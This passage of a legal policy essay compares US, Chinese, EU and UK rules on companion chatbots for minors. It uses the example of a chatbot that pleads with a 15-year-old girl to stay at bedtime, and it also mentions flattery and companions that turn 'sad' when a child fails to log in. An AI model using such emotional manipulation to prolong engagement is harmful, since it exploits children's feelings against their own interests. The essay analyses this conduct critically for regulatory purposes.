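Character.AI's characters clearly qualify. A general-purpose chatbot might too, if a boy tells it about his parents' divorce and it answers with sympathy, because the exchange involves an emotional disclosure. The operator could argue that a few kind sentences do not simulate an emotional interaction, but penalties of up to $250,000 per violation might lead it to make its chatbot colder towards teenagers or exclude them. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, civil-liberties and privacy groups have criticised the bill's language as too broad.

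The definition also lets operators keep young users if their chatbot has no persona, shows no affection and avoids emotional conversations, because such a chatbot is not an AI companion. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it describes the bill as a ban to keep children "off chatbots entirely". ITIF's other objections, that the bill restricts speech, requires intrusive age checks and leaves parents no say, are harder to answer. Under the committee's text, a mother could not give her shy 17-year-old permission to use a companion, even if she thought it helped.

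The ban would also start abruptly. On the day the act took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. A teenager who had talked to the same character for a year would lose it that day unless the operator had already phased it out. Some adult users of Replika grieved when an update changed their companion, so withdrawing companions gradually would be safer.

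Exclusion is easier to enforce in one respect, because enforcers could check whether a known minor had access without interpreting what the chatbot said. But the bill requires operators to exclude only users whom the age check identifies as minors. If a reasonable check wrongly classes the 15-year-old as an adult, nothing in the bill prohibits the plea. State distress provisions could fill that gap, since the bill preserves state laws that are "at least as protective". It is debatable whether a state law that regulates companions for minors is as protective as a law that excludes minors, though an operator could obey both.

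Senator Hawley's office reported that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill joined the Senate's calendar on 11 May (Congress Docket, *GUARD Act*). In September, the campaign page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable* still described it as "pending floor action". There was no sign of a Senate vote by early December, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

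It also faces competing proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four others on children's online safety in August, and that several senators had called the House's package "toothless".

### Requiring a product that cannot foreseeably cause harm

California's legislature tried a conditional ban in 2025. Under AB 1064, an operator could have offered a companion chatbot to a child only if the product was not foreseeably capable of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit conversation, or putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. The bill also listed optimising engagement in a way that overrode the chatbot's safety guardrails, a phrase that New York's legislators later used almost unchanged.

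The case for this approach comes from ordinary product safety. A toy company has to deal with a foreseeable choking hazard before it sells the toy. AB 1064 would have put the same burden on the operator, which knows its product far better than a parent or prosecutor does.

A language model is less predictable than a toy, and even thousands of test conversations without a harmful reply cannot show that it is incapable of producing one. The bill did not say how likely a harmful reply must be for a chatbot to count as "foreseeably capable" of it. Few chatbots could pass if a chance of one in a million conversations were enough to fail them, but many more could if the reply had to be reasonably likely.

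Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He supported the bill's aim but feared that its broad restrictions could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots, and he thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. The bill set a condition for offering these chatbots to under-18s, though operators might have found it impossible to meet. Ambrose, who welcomes the veto, describes the bill as a ban.

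Connecticut's law uses an industry-standards test, under which an operator can comply if its safeguards match those of the industry. The law therefore doesn't require the impossible of operators, who can comply even if their chatbots can still plead with a child.

### Audits and default limits: California's Adam's Law

California's second attempt succeeded when Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets minors use companion chatbots but gives operators many duties, most of which begin on 1 July 2027.

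Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of four "covered harms" to children and take steps to reduce any risk it finds:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

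One plea at bedtime would hardly count as severe psychological harm. However, the law also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, whether or not harm follows. It has no provision on simulated distress, but two of its clauses fit the girl's case. One covers discouraging a child from taking breaks, and the other covers claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". "Please don't go" falls under the first if going to bed is a break, and "I'll be so lonely" implies the capacity for emotion named in the second.

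The clause on breaks is stronger than Washington's because it does not require a statement to be "designed" to discourage them. It could also cover the curiosity hook from the Harvard experiment. Other clauses cover excessive flattery, simulated romantic interest, claims to understand a child through a special relationship, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

The law also bans dark patterns, but only in the design of the features and controls it requires. The ban would cover a confusing page for setting time limits, but probably not the plea, unless the chatbot was pressing the girl to change one of those settings.

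**Time limits.** By default, a child can chat for one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Persistent memory and push notifications are off, except that users aged 16 or over can resume stored conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The limits cap how much time an operator can gain from any tactic, including tactics nobody has thought to ban. But the girl could open a rival app when her two hours run out, and Ambrose expects children to create extra accounts and operators to challenge such limits under the First Amendment.

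If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It can notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. Parents are not alerted when a chatbot pleads with their child to stay.

An outside auditor must examine whether the operator has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029, and later ones every two years. The operator must publish a high-level summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

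An audit can uncover evidence that children don't see, such as test results showing that a character often pleads with users, or internal decisions to leave it unchanged. But the law sets no limit on how often a chatbot may plead and no common test for measuring it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for national evaluations of chatbot safety for minors, which could give auditors such a test (MacKenzie, *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*). The group also finds that current and proposed safeguards rely mainly on age gates and parental controls, with few protections built into the models.

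The audit requirement also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. That probably excludes many specialist companion apps, the kind of product that pleaded with users in the Harvard audit.

OpenAI supported SB 1119 even though Adam Raine's parents are suing the company. In January 2026 it had already agreed with Common Sense Media on a ballot proposal that included independent audits. The final law is easier for OpenAI to accept than AB 1064 would have been, because it lets the company keep teenage users and requires reasonable measures rather than a chatbot incapable of harm. OpenAI already estimates users' ages and offers parental controls, so it has less to build than a small competitor.

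Some child-safety groups wanted a stronger law, and this one could be stronger. A child can sue only for actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" and financial harm must exceed $1,000, so a child who only felt guilty about leaving a chatbot at bedtime would not be able to sue. Public prosecutors do not have to prove such harm and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one.

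SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties begin.

### Parental controls and transparency

In the fullest statement of ITIF's alternative, Ambrose argues that a feature which harms one child may be valuable to another, and that parents can judge this better than legislators. The think tank therefore wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag", a setting that a parent turns on once to tell apps that the user is underage. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, but adults would not have to prove their age to every chatbot.

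Ambrose also recommends parental controls on time spent, rewards and flattering language, as well as disclosure of paid content, digital literacy lessons, crisis protocols and more research. The report opposes government time limits, bans on minors' access and rules against sycophancy. It points out that a word like "please" may seem polite to one user and sycophantic to another.

Ambrose's report calls it a negative use of virtual rewards when a companion becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" after a child fails to log in. But Ambrose would rather require controls that let parents reduce this risk than ban the behaviour.

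There is a good argument for letting parents set time limits or decide whether a chatbot remembers past conversations, since a child with few friends might benefit from a longer session and a child with a learning disability might benefit from memory. It is much harder to think of a child who benefits when a chatbot makes her feel guilty about going to sleep. If hardly any informed parents would allow a chatbot to plead with their child to stay, letting families choose has little advantage over a ban.

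Parental controls also depend on parents knowing what their children use, and Pew's survey suggests that many do not. Protective default settings would solve much of this problem, but the legislature, rather than parents, would then be deciding for most families.

Ambrose cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice. Ambrose treats this as a reason to leave the behaviour alone and make the system around it safe. But if users like bad advice when it flatters them, their preference is a poor guide to what is good for them, especially if they are children.

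The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April 2026, shows how difficult it is to mandate parental control without dictating how parents use it. The bill would require verifiable parental consent before a minor could create a chatbot account. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026), teenagers without a linked family account would get the most protective settings, and parents would get tools to monitor chatbot use "at scale".

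Some critics of the bill want fewer restrictions. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it imposes a single approach on all parents. Ambrose approves of its emphasis on parents but warns that collecting logs of children's conversations could endanger children whose parents do not act in their best interests. A teenager who asks a chatbot about being gay may have good reason to keep the conversation from her parents. A ban on pleas does not require anyone to show parents such conversations.

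### China: a right to leave

China regulates what happens when a user tries to leave a chatbot conversation. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

The draft required emotional-companionship services to provide an easy way to leave and forbade them to obstruct users who chose to do so. When a user asked to leave, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service had to stop promptly. The rule applied whatever emotion the chatbot expressed, so it covered pleas, teasers and endless questions. It was closer to Hawaii's ban on discouraging disengagement than to Washington's list of feelings.

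The draft also prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health or dignity. Operators could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence, and they had to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services, and guardians had to have tools to limit time and block particular characters. The final measures go further and bar services from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

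China combines a ban on certain products with a rule on exits and parental controls. The exit rule is simple to test, but it could conflict with keeping a suicidal user in contact. The draft addressed that danger separately by requiring a human to take over when a user expressed a clear intention to attempt suicide. The measures are also part of a system of political censorship and require content to follow official values, so other countries could adopt the exit rule more easily than the whole scheme.

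### The European Union: manipulation that causes significant harm

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. The second ban suits cases involving children better, because an enforcer does not have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative.

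Both bans apply only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the Act is weak against a single plea, which may delay a user by less than a minute. Under the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, harm can build up over time and the company need not have intended it. Months of pleas that deprived a girl of sleep and damaged her health might therefore qualify. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

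European consumer law may be a better route. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive specifically bans traders' pleas about their livelihoods, and it also has a general ban on practices that distort consumers' decisions. In guidance from 2021, the European Commission counts continuing to use an online service as such a decision. A consumer authority could therefore argue that a plea unfairly influences the girl's decision to stay in the chat, and it would not have to prove significant harm to her health. But the guidance does not bind courts, which might consider a few more minutes of chat too remote from any transaction.

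The planned Digital Fairness Act could settle the point. The Commission has consulted on new consumer rules for dark patterns and addictive design, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Even if the proposal is prompt, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve it, so it would not protect children for some time. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

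### The United Kingdom: rules about content

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was written mainly for search engines and services that let users share content. It covers some chatbots, including those that search the web or let users share characters, but a child's private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

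That change would not cover the girl's case, because a plea to stay is not illegal content. The Act's separate duties to protect children focus on material such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In March 2026 the government began a consultation on children's online lives that asked about restricting their use of AI chatbots. The consultation could lead to a rule on companionship itself.

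Existing consumer law offers a possible claim, as in the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 bans unfair commercial practices and lets the competition authority fine companies directly, up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The authority would still have to connect the plea to a decision about a product, which would be easiest if the girl were trying to cancel a subscription.

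### One goodnight under each rule

The results below assume that the operator knows the girl is 15 and that each law covers its product. They are likely readings of the texts, some of which are not yet in force.

| Rule | Does the plea break it? | What an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's distress provision, from January 2027 | Yes, if safeguards were inadequate | The wish to leave, the reply and the lack of reasonable measures |
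| GUARD Act, proposed | No, but letting her in does | Her age classification and her access to an AI companion |
| AB 1064, vetoed | Probably not by itself | That the chatbot was foreseeably capable of a listed behaviour |
| Connecticut's law, from 2027 | Only if the technique was intended to extend the chat | Intention, and measures below industry standards |
| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Probably, if safeguards were inadequate | The reply and the lack of reasonable measures |
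| ITIF's proposals | No | Nothing about the plea, unless a required parental control failed |
| China's exit rule, as drafted | Probably | That she asked to leave and the service did not stop |
| EU AI Act | Unlikely for a single plea | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm |
| UK Online Safety Act | Probably not | No clear route based on the plea alone |

The chat log is almost enough to prove a violation of China's exit rule. In Washington and California, the enforcer also needs the operator's tests and safety records, because a chatbot can plead with a child even when the operator has reasonable safeguards. Under the EU's AI Act, a log of one evening proves very little, and the case would depend on months of conversations and evidence about the girl's health.

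The company that offers the chatbot to the public is usually responsible for a breach. If an app runs on another developer's model, these American laws hold the app's operator responsible for the plea, even if the model learned it before the operator bought access. The EU's bans can apply both to the company that puts an AI system on the market and to one that uses it. None of these laws would place the operator's duties on a stranger who wrote the character as "terrified of being alone".
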